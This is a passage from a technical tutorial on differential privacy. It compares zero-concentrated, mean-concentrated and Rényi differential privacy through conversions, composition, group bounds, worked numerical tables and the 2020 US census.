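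D_α(M(x)‖M(x′)) ≤ ξ + ρα.

With ρ = 0 the line is flat, and (ξ, 0)-zCDP is exactly pure differential privacy with ε = ξ. For randomized response, a flat line at height 1 is tighter than the sloped line at every order above 2. Bun and Steinke nevertheless recommend the one-parameter form for most purposes. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on training machine learning models privately, uses only that form. Gaussian differential privacy, another one-parameter standard, also uses Gaussian noise as its reference but compares the errors of an attacker's best statistical test instead of the moments.

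### The tail bound and the conversion to (ε, δ)

The tail bound comes from the same Markov argument as in RDP, except that every order is now available. For any t > 0 and any order α, a ρ-zCDP mechanism has

Pr[Z > ρ + t] ≤ exp( (α − 1)(ρα − ρ − t) ).

With λ = α − 1, the exponent is ρλ² − tλ. It is smallest at λ = t/(2ρ), where it equals −t²/(4ρ), so

Pr[Z > ρ + t] ≤ exp(−t²/(4ρ)).

The best order, 1 + t/(2ρ), rises with t. Bounding larger and rarer losses this tightly takes higher and higher orders, so the definition has to cover every order.

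To get an (ε, δ) guarantee, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t. This gives t = 2√(ρ·log(1/δ)). A ρ-zCDP mechanism is therefore (ε, δ)-differentially private for every δ between 0 and 1, with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ·log(1/δ)).

The order that attains it is α = 1 + √(log(1/δ)/ρ). The basic RDP conversion, applied to the curve ρα, gives the same ε when the analyst picks that order. For the two-parameter form, ξ adds to ε. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the formula gives:

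| ρ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 38.2 | 12.8 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| ε | 0.75 | 2.45 | 5.76 | 8.43 | 21.6 |

The parameters ρ and ε are on different scales. At ρ = 0.01 the converted ε is 75 times as large, because the square-root term dominates, and in that range halving ε requires cutting ρ to about a quarter. The best order ranges from below 3 to almost 40. An RDP curve stored on a fixed list of orders would need to cover that whole range, while the zCDP formula is already optimized over the order.

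Analysts often start from a target (ε, δ) and work backwards. Solving the formula for ρ gives

ρ = ( √(ε + log(1/δ)) − √(log(1/δ)) )²,

which is close to ε²/(4·log(1/δ)) when ε is small. A target of (1, 10⁻⁶) allows ρ = 0.0175. One count of sensitivity 1 then needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5.4, and a hundred counts that share the budget equally need 54 each.

A single ρ gives an ε for every δ at once. Bun and Steinke prove that this family of guarantees implies zCDP, but with worse parameters. Starting from ρ = 0.01, converting to every (ε, δ) pair and then converting back gives (2.24, 0.01)-zCDP. The bound on the Rényi divergence of order α is then 2.24 + 0.01α instead of 0.01α, which is far weaker than the original guarantee.

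### Moving between mCDP and zCDP

Every (μ, τ)-mCDP mechanism satisfies (μ − τ²/2, τ²/2)-zCDP. The privacy loss is the sum of its mean, which contributes at most λμ to the log moment, and its deviation from the mean, which contributes at most λ²τ²/2. Dividing by λ and substituting λ = α − 1 gives the line (μ − τ²/2) + (τ²/2)α. For Gaussian noise, μ = τ²/2, so the line passes through the origin and the bound is exact.

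The other direction is harder, because mCDP limits both tails of the loss around its mean, while the zCDP inequality for a pair (x, x′) directly limits only the upper tail. The inequality for the swapped pair (x′, x) limits the lower tail, because an output with a very negative loss on x has a very positive loss on x′. Bun and Steinke combine the two inequalities to show that (ξ, ρ)-zCDP implies mCDP with μ = ξ + ρ and a τ of order √(ξ + 2ρ). For Gaussian noise with a small ρ, their proof gives a τ of about 4√ρ, which is 2.8 times the true value of √(2ρ).

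The difference between the definitions matters most under post-processing. Post-processing cannot raise the Rényi divergence at any order, so zCDP's linear bound still holds afterward. mCDP is not always preserved. Bun and Steinke give a counterexample in which the dataset contains one secret bit, recorded as −1 or +1, and the mechanism adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1. The two possible answers are 2 apart, so the privacy loss is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the mechanism satisfies both (2, 2)-mCDP and 2-zCDP.

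Suppose someone rounds the output y before publishing it, to +1 if y is above 3, to −1 if y is below −3, and to 0 otherwise. If the secret bit is +1, the published value is 0 in about 97.7% of runs, with no loss. It is +1 in 2.3% of runs, with a loss of 6.6, and −1 in 3 runs out of 100,000. At λ = 2, (2, 2)-mCDP requires the average of exp(λ(Z − E[Z])) to be at most e⁸, or 2,981. The average is about 8,700, so the rounded output violates (2, 2)-mCDP, although an attacker learns less from it than from y.

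Rounding lowers the average of exp(2Z), the moment that zCDP limits, from e¹² (about 163,000) to 11,700. But it also lowers the mean loss from 2 to 0.15, which causes the violation, because mCDP measures deviations from the mean and a loss of 6.6 is now further from it.

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, explain why this property matters to a statistical agency. Anyone can analyse a published table further without access to the confidential data, so a sound accounting system should not count that analysis as additional privacy loss. They compare violations to hidden costs or surprise billing. They also show that the plain tail probability of the loss lacks this property. Suppose a mechanism publishes two independent randomized responses to the same question, each true with probability 0.731. The total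 loss exceeds 0.5 only when both responses are true, which happens with probability 0.53. If a reader throws the second response away, the probability that the loss exceeds 0.5 rises to 0.73, although the reader has only discarded information.

Bun and Steinke point out that any amount of post-processing worsens an mCDP guarantee by at most constant factors, since one can convert it to zCDP, post-process, and convert back. They regard the two definitions as versions of the same concept. They concede that the stricter mCDP may have some advantage, but expect zCDP to be enough for most applications. zCDP has since been used for the noisy measurements of the 2020 US census, according to Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026) in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*.

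### One number to add up

If one mechanism satisfies ρ₁-zCDP and another satisfies ρ₂-zCDP, releasing both outputs satisfies (ρ₁ + ρ₂)-zCDP. This follows from RDP composition at each order α, since the bounds ρ₁α and ρ₂α add to (ρ₁ + ρ₂)α. As with RDP, the second mechanism may depend on the first output. In the two-parameter form, the ξ's also add.

The analyst therefore needs no list of orders and can treat ρ as a budget. With a total of 0.0175, she might allocate 0.01 to one important table and divide the rest among fifty minor counts, at 0.00015 each, and the total guarantee stays at (1, 10⁻⁶). *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2025) attributes the wide use of zCDP partly to its composition property. For Gaussian noise the sum is exact, because each mechanism's Rényi divergence equals its linear bound at every order.

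### Groups

A ρ-zCDP mechanism satisfies k²ρ-zCDP for groups of k people. The proof shows where the high orders come in. Let P be the output distribution on the original dataset, R the distribution after k − 1 people's records have changed, and Q the distribution after the last one has changed too. Hölder's inequality gives

D_α(P‖Q) ≤ kα/(kα − 1) · D_β(P‖R) + D_{kα}(R‖Q), with β = (kα − 1)/(k − 1).

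Suppose the result holds for k − 1 people. The first divergence is at most (k − 1)²ρβ, so the whole first term is at most k(k − 1)ρα. The last divergence concerns one person, so it is at most ρkα. The two bounds sum to k²ρα, and the result follows for every k by induction.

The proof bounds the group's divergence at order α using one person's bound at order kα. RDP at a single order gives no bound at higher orders, so under Mironov's rule the order shrinks as the group grows. zCDP bounds every order, so the group's guarantee also holds at every order. The factor k² is the best possible, since k people can shift a Gaussian mechanism's answer by kΔ, which multiplies Δ²/(2σ²) by k². Dwork and Rothblum had proved nearly the same growth for mCDP, but with small correction terms and only for groups that are small compared with 1/τ.

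An (ε, δ) record deteriorates faster. Take a mechanism with ρ = 0.01, which converts to (0.75, 10⁻⁶). Changing one record at a time multiplies ε by k, but it multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k − 1)ε):

| Group size k | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ for the group | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| ε at δ = 10⁻⁶, from the group's ρ | 0.75 | 1.53 | 3.13 | 6.59 | 14.5 |
| ε from the (0.75, 10⁻⁶) record alone | 0.75 | 1.51 | 3.01 | 6.03 | 12.1 |
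| δ from the (0.75, 10⁻⁶) record alone | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.15 |

For a group of sixteen people, the (ε, δ) record allows a 15% chance of complete exposure, and for nineteen or more it guarantees nothing. In general, an (ε, δ) guarantee disappears at a group size of about log(1/δ)/ε. The zCDP guarantee for sixteen people is weak, but it still rules out complete exposure.

### What the bound rules out

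Like any finite moment bound, zCDP excludes mechanisms that can expose someone outright, however rarely. Some useful algorithms do this. Dwork and Rothblum give the example of propose-test-release, which first runs a private test of whether the dataset is "safe" and then a second step that protects privacy only if it is. The test can pass an unsafe dataset with a small probability.

The clearest case is the histogram, a count of how many records fall into each category. *Differential Privacy on Finite Computers* (2017) describes a stability-based version, which adds noise only to categories that occur in the data and publishes those whose noisy count passes a threshold. If a category contains only one person, it can appear in the output on the true dataset but never on the neighbouring dataset without that person, so its appearance has infinite privacy loss. A high threshold makes this very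 unlikely, and the algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Because empty categories receive no noise, the error is on the order of log(1/δ)/ε, however many categories exist.

Bun and Steinke proved that no zCDP mechanism can match this. Suppose that all n records fall into one category, picked at random out of T. Any two such datasets differ in at most n records, so by the group bound the mean loss between them is at most n²ρ. This also limits the information that the output can carry about the chosen category to n²ρ, measured in natural-log units. An accurate histogram identifies the category, which takes log T units. So n²ρ has to be at least about log T, and

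n ≥ about √(log(T)/ρ).

At ρ = 0.01, their inequality implies that identifying the category with 95% probability takes at least 36 records for a million categories, 51 for 10¹² and 148 for 10¹⁰⁰. If the number of categories is unlimited, as with free text, no number of records is enough.

Gaussian noise comes within a constant factor of this limit. Replacing one record changes two counts by 1 each, so adding noise with variance 1/ρ to every count satisfies ρ-zCDP. At ρ = 0.01 the standard deviation is 10, and with 95% probability the largest error among a million counts is below 58.

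In practice the extra error is often small. A ρ that matches a given (ε, δ) target is about ε²/(4·log(1/δ)), so the lower bound becomes 2√(log(T)·log(1/δ))/ε. Ignoring constants, this is 2√(log(T)/log(1/δ)) times the error of the stability-based histogram. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the factor is 2 for a million categories and about 8 for 10¹⁰⁰. The separation therefore matters mainly when there are vastly more categories than 1/δ. *Approximate DBSCAN under Differential Privacy* (2025) makes a similar point for pure differential privacy, whose histograms match the accuracy of stability-based ones, up to constants, when the number of categories is at most a fixed power of 1/δ.

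Other tasks have no such penalty. Estimating the averages of d yes/no attributes under zCDP requires on the order of √(d/ρ) records. The same substitution turns this into √(d·log(1/δ))/ε, which matches the requirement under (ε, δ)-differential privacy up to logarithmic factors. Pure differential privacy requires d/ε.

Bun and Steinke also bound the advantage of zCDP over pure differential privacy. For queries that are averages over the records, any accurate zCDP mechanism can be matched by a purely differentially private one that has similar error on a dataset about quadratically larger. Their proof does not construct the pure mechanism from the zCDP one.

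### Approximate zCDP

To readmit stability-based algorithms, Bun and Steinke proposed a relaxation with a small probability of failure. A mechanism satisfies δ-approximate ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbouring x and x′, there are events E and E′, each with probability at least 1 − δ under its own dataset, such that the linear bound holds in both directions once one conditions on them:

D_α(M(x) given E ‖ M(x′) given E′) ≤ ρα for every α above 1, and the same with x and x′ exchanged.

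This is ordinary zCDP when δ = 0. In the two-parameter form, setting ρ = 0 gives exactly (ξ, δ)-differential privacy.

Any (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism satisfies δ-approximate ½ε²-zCDP. The proof uses a result of Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath. For a fixed pair of neighbouring datasets, one can simulate any such mechanism from a randomized response that, with probability δ, reveals outright which dataset is the input, and otherwise behaves like the pure version with the same ε. Conditional on the event E that the input is not revealed outright, the mechanism is purely ε-differentially private, which implies ½ε²-zCDP.

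Under composition, the ρ's add and the failure probabilities combine to at most their sum, so an analyst can account for both types of mechanism together. Suppose she publishes a stability-based histogram that is (0.1, 10⁻⁷)-differentially private and a set of Gaussian counts with a total ρ of 0.01. The histogram contributes ρ = 0.005, so the whole release is 10⁻⁷-approximate 0.015-zCDP. She then converts this to (ε, δ)-differential privacy, using 9 × 10⁻⁷ for the conversion and adding the histogram's 10⁻⁷, and gets ε = 0.93 at a total δ of 10⁻⁶.

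The relaxation gives up the k²ρ guarantee for groups. It could not avoid the histogram lower bound otherwise, because that bound depends on the group guarantee. The relaxation also reintroduces a chance of complete exposure, so the analyst must fix part of δ before running the mechanisms.

Bun and Steinke mention another solution, requiring the linear bound only up to some highest order m. Their proof for a group of k people uses one person's bound at order kα, so it would fail for groups larger than m. They did not explore this version, but later work developed a similar definition, truncated concentrated differential privacy.

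## What each definition implies about the other

Rényi differential privacy (RDP) and zCDP both bound the Rényi divergence D_α between a mechanism's output distributions on neighbouring datasets, so most of the implications between them have short proofs. They differ in which orders α they cover and in the shape of the bound. In the table, ε(α) is the exact RDP curve, meaning the largest divergence at each order over all neighbouring pairs, in both directions.

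| A mechanism that satisfies | also satisfies | but may violate |
|---|---|---|
| ρ-zCDP | (α, ρα)-RDP at every order above 1 | pure differential privacy at every ε |
| (α, ε)-RDP at one finite order | (β, ε)-RDP at every order β below α | RDP at every higher order, and zCDP at every ρ |
| RDP at every order, with curve ε(α) | ρ-zCDP, if ρ is at least ε(α)/α at every order | zCDP at every ρ, if ε(α)/α has no upper limit |
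| pure ε-differential privacy | ½ε²-zCDP | zCDP at much smaller ρ |

### The smallest ρ for a given curve

A mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP exactly when it satisfies (α, ρα)-RDP at every order α > 1, as Kifer and colleagues state. If its RDP curve is ε(α), the smallest valid ρ is therefore the supremum of ε(α)/α over all α > 1. On a graph of the curve, this ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the point at order α.

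For randomized response with p = 0.731, the ratio of the Rényi divergence to its order is 0.46 as the order tends to 1, 0.37 at order 2 and 0.06 at order 16. The smallest ρ for which the mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP is therefore 0.46, which is the mean privacy loss. In *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, Harrison and Manurangsi prove that the ratio is also largest as the order tends to 1 for several standard mechanisms.

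They also found an exception, in which the smallest ρ can exceed the mean loss. Suppose a survey question has k possible answers, and each respondent reports the true one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. The smallest ρ is still the mean loss for up to six answers, but it eventually exceeds the mean loss as k grows. At ε = 1, this first happens at nine answers. With 1,000 answers and ε = 1, the loss is +1 with probability 0.0027, −1 with probability 0.001, and zero otherwise. The mean loss is only 0.0017, but ε(α)/α peaks at 0.039 near order 13, so using the mean loss as ρ would understate ρ by a factor of 23.

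Applying the same division to the two-parameter bound ξ + ρα gives ξ/α + ρ, which approaches ξ + ρ as the order α falls to 1. Every (ξ, ρ)-zCDP mechanism therefore satisfies (ξ + ρ)-zCDP. The second parameter can describe a curve more closely, but every mechanism with a two-parameter bound also has a one-parameter bound.

No ρ is valid for a curve that is infinite from some order upwards, or for one that is finite everywhere but grows faster than linearly. For example, if the probability of a loss above z falls like exp(−z^1.5), the divergence grows like the square of the order.

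### What ρ leaves out

A mechanism's Rényi curve determines its smallest ρ, but mechanisms with the same smallest ρ can have different curves. Gaussian noise with σ = 1.04Δ and randomized response with p = 0.731 both have a smallest ρ of 0.46, but the Gaussian curve keeps rising while the randomized response curve levels off. At ε = 1, randomized response needs no δ, while the Gaussian mechanism needs a δ of 0.11.

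According to *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration*, the full, exact Rényi curve for a given pair of output distributions determines their exact (ε, δ) curve. The paper proposes using the gap ρα − D_α to measure the information lost by keeping only ρ.

### One order never gives a linear bound

A Rényi divergence bound at one finite order does not imply zCDP for any ρ unless the bound is zero. A counterexample is a mechanism whose divergence is tiny at that order but infinite at some higher one.

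Noise whose variance depends on the data provides it. Suppose a mechanism sets its noise level by looking at the dataset, and that it adds Gaussian noise with variance 1.1 on x and variance 1 on the neighbour x′, around the same answer. This is a milder version of the earlier example with variances 2 and 1. The formula that van Erven and Harremoës give for two normal distributions becomes

D_α = 1/(1 − α) · log( √(1.1 − 0.1α) / 1.1^((1 − α)/2) ),

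and it holds only while 1.1 − 0.1α is positive, which means below order 11.

| Order α | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10.9 | 11 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence when x is the true dataset | 0.0050 | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.080 | 0.18 | ∞ |

The divergence becomes infinite at order 11 because of how fast the privacy loss grows with the noise. If the noise takes the value y, the loss Z is about 0.0455y² − 0.048. The moment of order α is the average of exp((α − 1)Z), which grows like exp(0.0455(α − 1)y²), while the density of the noise falls like exp(−0.4545y²). Below order 11 the density falls faster than the exponential grows, so the average is finite. At order 11 the growth and the decay cancel, so the average is infinite.

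If the datasets are swapped, the divergence is 0.0041 at order 2 and 0.0144 at order 10, and it stays finite at every order because the loss never exceeds 0.048. The guarantee must cover both directions, so it fails at any order where the divergence in the original direction is infinite.

This mechanism satisfies (2, 0.0051)-RDP and (10, 0.081)-RDP, and the best order, about 10.7, gives ε = 1.56 at δ = 10⁻⁶. It does not satisfy ρ-zCDP for any ρ, because that would require its divergence at order 11 to be at most 11ρ, and the divergence there is infinite. The same is true of (ξ, ρ)-zCDP, whose bound at order 11, ξ + 11ρ, is also finite.

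The exclusion is weak evidence of how private the mechanism is, since a loss above 1 has a probability of only about 5 in a million. The mechanism does satisfy approximate zCDP, because on both datasets the noise stays within ±5.13 with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁶, and within that range the loss is at most 1.15 in either direction. However, approximate zCDP requires the analyst to accept a fixed failure probability, which the RDP curve does not.

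Moving the two variances closer together extends the example to every (α, ε) with ε above zero. With variances 1 + s and 1, the divergence is infinite at every order from 1 + 1/s up. As s shrinks, the divergence at any fixed order tends to zero, but it is still infinite at high enough orders. A small enough s therefore gives a mechanism that satisfies (α, ε)-RDP but is not ρ-zCDP for any ρ.

A longer list of orders does not help. At s = 0.001, the ratio ε(α)/α is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ at order 2 and 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ at order 64, so the values up to order 64 look almost exactly like those of Gaussian noise with a tiny ρ, but the divergence is infinite from order 1,001.

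If the list includes a finite value at order ∞, which is a pure guarantee, the analyst can derive a valid ρ from the list. The divergence never decreases as the order rises, so between two listed orders it is at most the value at the upper one. The randomized response values listed earlier, which run from 0.74 at order 2 to 1 at order ∞, give ρ = 0.74. The smallest valid ρ is 0.46, and listing more orders near 1 would give a value closer to it.

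### From pure privacy to a linear bound

A pure guarantee limits the divergence to ε at every order, and ε is at most εα, so every ε-differentially private mechanism satisfies ε-zCDP. This bound is very loose for small ε. Bun and Steinke proved that ρ = ½ε² suffices, which at ε = 0.1 is 0.005 instead of 0.1.

The proof first finds the worst mechanism. For a fixed pair of datasets, the likelihood ratio P(y)/Q(y) lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The proof replaces each output's ratio with one of these two extremes, picked at random so that its average stays the same. Because x^α is convex, this replacement can only increase the average of the αth power, and with it the divergence. The privacy loss is now always +ε or −ε.

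The average ratio under Q has to equal 1, and this fixes the probabilities. Under P, the loss is +ε with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and −ε otherwise, which is exactly randomized response. No ε-differentially private mechanism has a larger divergence at any order, so for all of them

D_α ≤ 1/(α − 1) · log( (e^(αε) + e^((1 − α)ε)) / (e^ε + 1) ).

It remains to show that the right-hand side is at most ½ε²α. There is a quick way. The fraction inside the logarithm equals cosh((α − ½)ε)/cosh(ε/2), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. The derivative of log cosh(t) is tanh(t), so the logarithm of the fraction is the area under tanh(t) from t = ε/2 to t = (α − ½)ε. Since tanh(t) is at most t, this area is at most

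½ε²·((α − ½)² − ¼) = ½ε²·α(α − 1),

and dividing by α − 1 gives ½ε²α.

Over this range, the ratio tanh(t)/t is largest at t = ε/2. Using its value there in place of 1 in the same argument lowers the bound to ρ = ε·tanh(ε/2), the optimal conversion in *Tight RDP & zCDP Bounds from Pure DP*. No smaller ρ works for every ε-differentially private mechanism, because ε·tanh(ε/2) is the mean loss of randomized response.

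| ε | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ from ½ε² | 0.005 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Smallest ρ for all ε-differentially private mechanisms | 0.005 | 0.46 | 1.52 | 3.86 |
| Order at which the smallest ρ gives ρα = ε | 20 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.04 |

For small ε, the simple formula ρ = ½ε² is almost exact. Above ε = 2, it gives a weaker bound than the trivial ρ = ε, and the optimal value is smaller than both. Mironov gives an easier proof of a weaker version, with 2ε² in place of ½ε².

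The last row shows where the linear bound stops being useful. At ε = 0.1, the bound ρα reaches ε at order 20, and at order 100 it is 0.5, while the true divergence is at most 0.1. An analyst who keeps only ρ = 0.005 and converts it back for a single release gets ε = 0.53 at δ = 10⁻⁶, even though the mechanism satisfies ε = 0.1 with δ = 0.

### Testing Mironov's contrast

According to Mironov, the concentrated definitions require a linear bound on all positive moments of the privacy loss, while Rényi differential privacy applies to one moment at a time. He describes his definition as less restrictive and says it "allows for more accurate numerical analyses".

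The substance is right, but the first part is loosely worded. The linear bound applies to the Rényi divergence, not to the log moment, and mCDP also limits negative moments.

RDP is less restrictive than zCDP. Every zCDP mechanism satisfies RDP at every order, but the mechanism above with variances 1.1 and 1 satisfies RDP at orders below 11 and is not zCDP for any ρ. *Rao Differential Privacy* (2025), which builds a privacy definition from differential geometry, calls the requirement that the bound hold at every order "quite strong".

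RDP's accuracy advantage over zCDP comes from keeping the bound at many orders. A bound at one order is usually less accurate than zCDP. For example, (10, 0.1)-RDP and 0.01-zCDP allow the same divergence at order 10, but at δ = 10⁻⁶ they convert to ε = 1.64 and ε = 0.75, respectively. The full curve never converts to a larger ε than ρ does, because ε(α) is at most ρα at every order and the conversion adds the same term to both. The size of the improvement depends on the curve. For one run of randomized response with p = 0.731 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the full curve gives ε = 1, while the smallest valid ρ gives ε = 5.5.

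### Are they the same thing?

People who work mainly with Gaussian noise can treat the two definitions as interchangeable. *Combinatorial Privacy* (2026) analyses a protocol that lets several parties add up private data. The Rényi divergence of its Gaussian step is exactly linear in the order, with ρ ≈ 1.125. The paper finds that the zCDP formula exactly matches the optimized Rényi conversion, with both giving ε ≈ 9.0 at δ = 10⁻⁶, and calls the frameworks equivalent for this class of mechanisms.

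That equivalence holds only when the RDP curve is known at every order and is a straight line through the origin. A bound at a single order does not give a valid ρ.

The difference matters when an analyst adds guarantees from several sources. If she tracks RDP at a list of orders, she can include any zCDP mechanism by entering ρα at each order, without weakening its guarantee at those orders. If she tracks zCDP, she can't always include an RDP mechanism. Suppose she has a Gaussian release with ρ = 0.01 and a second mechanism known only to satisfy (10, 0.1)-RDP. At order 10 the two bounds add up to 0.2, which converts to ε = 1.74 at δ = 10⁻⁶. She cannot compute a total with zCDP unless she bounds the second mechanism's divergence at every order.

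## Noise added to the full dataset: when the two totals agree and when they differ

The standard mechanisms that add noise to a result computed from every record, rather than from a random sample, have RDP curves with short formulas. An analyst can therefore add the curves of several such mechanisms, separately add their smallest ρ values, and compare the two totals. The totals below use the basic conversions at δ = 10⁻⁶.

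### Gaussian noise: a straight line

Suppose a query has the answer 0 on the true dataset and Δ on a neighbour, and the mechanism adds Gaussian noise with variance σ². The density of the output y is proportional to exp(−y²/(2σ²)) on the true dataset and to exp(−(y − Δ)²/(2σ²)) on the neighbour. The privacy loss is the log of their ratio:

Z = ((y − Δ)² − y²)/(2σ²) = (Δ² − 2Δy)/(2σ²).

The y² terms cancel, so the loss is a linear function of a normal variable. This is why it is normal too, with the mean ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) and variance 2ρ given earlier, and its Rényi divergence is

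D_α = ρα = αΔ²/(2σ²).

For a query of sensitivity 1 this is α/(2σ²), as Mironov states it. Neighbours whose answers differ by less than Δ have a smaller divergence at every order, so a pair whose answers differ by exactly Δ is always the worst case. The RDP curve is therefore the same line as the linear bound.

The sum of several such lines is also a line, so the two totals agree for any composition of Gaussian mechanisms, whatever their noise levels. Mironov points out that n releases with noise σ behave like one release with noise σ/√n. Releases with different noise levels also behave like a single release. For example, three counts with σ = 5Δ, 10Δ and 20Δ have ρ = 0.02, 0.005 and 0.00125, which add up to 0.02625, the ρ of a single count with σ = 4.36Δ. Both methods convert this total to ε = 1.23.

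In practice, zCDP can give a slightly smaller ε than RDP, because the stored RDP curve may not include the best order. The best order for these three counts is 23.9, and an analyst who stored the curve only at orders 16 and 32 would get ε = 1.29.

Gaussian noise is also a common choice. In *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested noise with density proportional to exp(−|x|^β/σ), where β = 1 gives Laplace noise and β = 2 gives Gaussian noise. They tested it in two standard methods of private machine learning, one that adds noise to each training step and one that adds noise to the votes of an ensemble of models. Gaussian noise did at least as well as noise with any other β they tried.

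In the same family, Gaussian noise (β = 2) is a boundary case for the linear bound. With exponent β, the divergence grows roughly like α^(β − 1) at high orders, which is slower than linear when β < 2. When β > 2, the divergence eventually rises above every line, so no ρ is valid. The voting experiments went up to β = 4, where the divergence grows like α³.

### The 2020 census

The 2020 US census fits the straight-line case. According to Kifer and colleagues, the redistricting file that the Census Bureau released on 12 August 2021 was the first to carry formal privacy guarantees. The published counts are whole numbers, and the noise used to produce them came from a discrete Gaussian, which takes only integer values.

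Discrete noise changes the calculation very little. If the two answers differ by a whole number m, completing the square in the average that defines the divergence gives the factor exp(α(α − 1)m²/(2σ²)), just as for continuous noise. This is multiplied by the sum over the integers of a bell curve shifted by (α − 1)m, divided by the same sum without the shift. The ratio is 1 when the shift is a whole number and at most 1 otherwise. The divergence therefore equals its value for continuous noise at every whole-number order and is slightly lower in between. No ρ smaller than Δ²/(2σ²) is valid, and recording the full curve would add almost no information.

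An agency that divides a budget among many tables can add the ρ of each table. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) analyzes the census guarantee using ρ alone. The Census Bureau's budget document converts the zCDP result to an (ε, δ) guarantee at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, with a headline figure of ε = 19.61. Gaussian differential privacy is the obvious alternative with one parameter, but Chen and colleagues know of no direct guarantee in that framework for the discrete Gaussian, so analysts currently have to derive one from ρ.

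### Randomized response and Laplace noise: curves that level off

Under pure ε-differential privacy, a mechanism's curve starts at its mean loss and levels off at or below ε. Randomized response, whose loss is always +ε or −ε, has the highest curve of all such mechanisms.

Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε has a loss that can also fall between the two extremes. Take the answers 0 and Δ again. In half of all runs the noise pushes the output away from the neighbour's answer, and the loss is exactly +ε. With probability ½e^(−ε) the output lands beyond the neighbour's answer, and the loss is −ε. Otherwise it lands between the two, and the loss runs from +ε down to −ε. Averaging exp((α − 1)Z) over the three cases gives

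D_α = 1/(α − 1) · log( α/(2α − 1) · e^((α − 1)ε) + (α − 1)/(2α − 1) · e^(−αε) ).

The smallest ρ for Laplace noise is the mean loss, ε + e^(−ε) − 1, just as the smallest ρ for randomized response is its mean loss, ε·tanh(ε/2). Harrison and Manurangsi proved the Laplace value, which had been a conjecture. They fix the order α and show that the gap between the line ρα and the curve is zero at ε = 0 and never shrinks as ε grows, because sinh(x)/x increases with x. The line therefore stays on or above the curve for every ε.

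With ε = 1, the curves and their tightest lines compare as follows:

| Order α | → 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized response, curve | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Randomized response, line | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.85 | 3.70 | 7.39 | ∞ |
| Laplace noise, curve | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Laplace noise, line | 0.37 | 0.74 | 1.47 | 2.94 | 5.89 | ∞ |

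A count with Laplace noise has a lower ρ than randomized response at the same ε because its privacy loss is less often at the maximum. This advantage disappears if the noise takes only whole-number values. With discrete Laplace noise on a count of sensitivity 1, the output can't fall strictly between the counts on two neighboring datasets, so the loss is always +ε or −ε and the mechanism has exactly the same curve as randomized response.

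### Repeating one mechanism

Whether the bend matters depends on which order gives the best conversion. Take 100 runs of randomized response at ε = 0.1. The smallest ρ for one run is 0.1·tanh(0.05) = 0.004996, so the total is 0.4996, which converts to

0.4996 + 2√(0.4996 · 13.82) = 5.75.

The RDP total is the minimum of 100·D_α + 13.82/(α − 1) over the order α, which is 5.58 at α = 6.8. At that order, the concentrated DP line is only 6% above the curve D_α, so the two totals differ by 3%.

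For 10 runs at ε = 1, the total ρ under zCDP is 4.62, which converts to ε = 20.6, about twice the largest loss that can occur. The RDP total keeps falling as the order rises and tends to 10, the basic composition bound. This is essentially the true answer. All ten runs report the truth with probability 0.731¹⁰, about 4%, and the total loss is then exactly 10. Because this event is much more likely than δ, the true ε cannot be much below 10.

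Laplace noise behaves the same way. For a hundred runs at ε = 0.1, the total is 5.48 from the curve and 5.65 from ρ. For ten runs at ε = 1, it is 10 from the curve and 17.9 from ρ.

The next table separates the number of runs from the total ρ. Each column is a composition of randomized responses with a total ρ close to 0.5, split over more and more runs:

| Runs, and ε of each | 1 at 1 | 4 at 0.5 | 25 at 0.2 | 100 at 0.1 | 400 at 0.05 |
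|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ρ | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best order for the RDP total | ∞ | ∞ | 12.5 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| ε from the RDP curve | 1 | 2 | 4.92 | 5.58 | 5.71 |
| ε from ρ | 5.52 | 5.69 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.76 |

The zCDP total barely changes because ρ is nearly the same in every column, but the true risk differs greatly. The privacy loss from a single run can't exceed 1, while the total loss from 400 small runs is approximately normally distributed and can occasionally be large.

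For small ε, ρ is about ½ε² per run, so for k runs the best order for the zCDP total satisfies

(α − 1)ε ≈ √(2·log(1/δ)/k).

The Rényi curve of one run is nearly straight while αε is well below 1 and flattens once αε passes 1. Whether the conversion happens on the straight part depends on the number of runs and δ, and hardly at all on ε. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the order α used for the conversion gives an αε of about 0.53 for 100 runs, 1.05 for 25 runs and 5.3 for a single run.

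When ε per run is larger, it takes more runs for the zCDP total to fall below the basic composition total. At ε = 1, this happens at the 89th run. An analyst could always report the smaller total, but she would then have to keep the pure ε values alongside ρ.

### Mixing mechanisms

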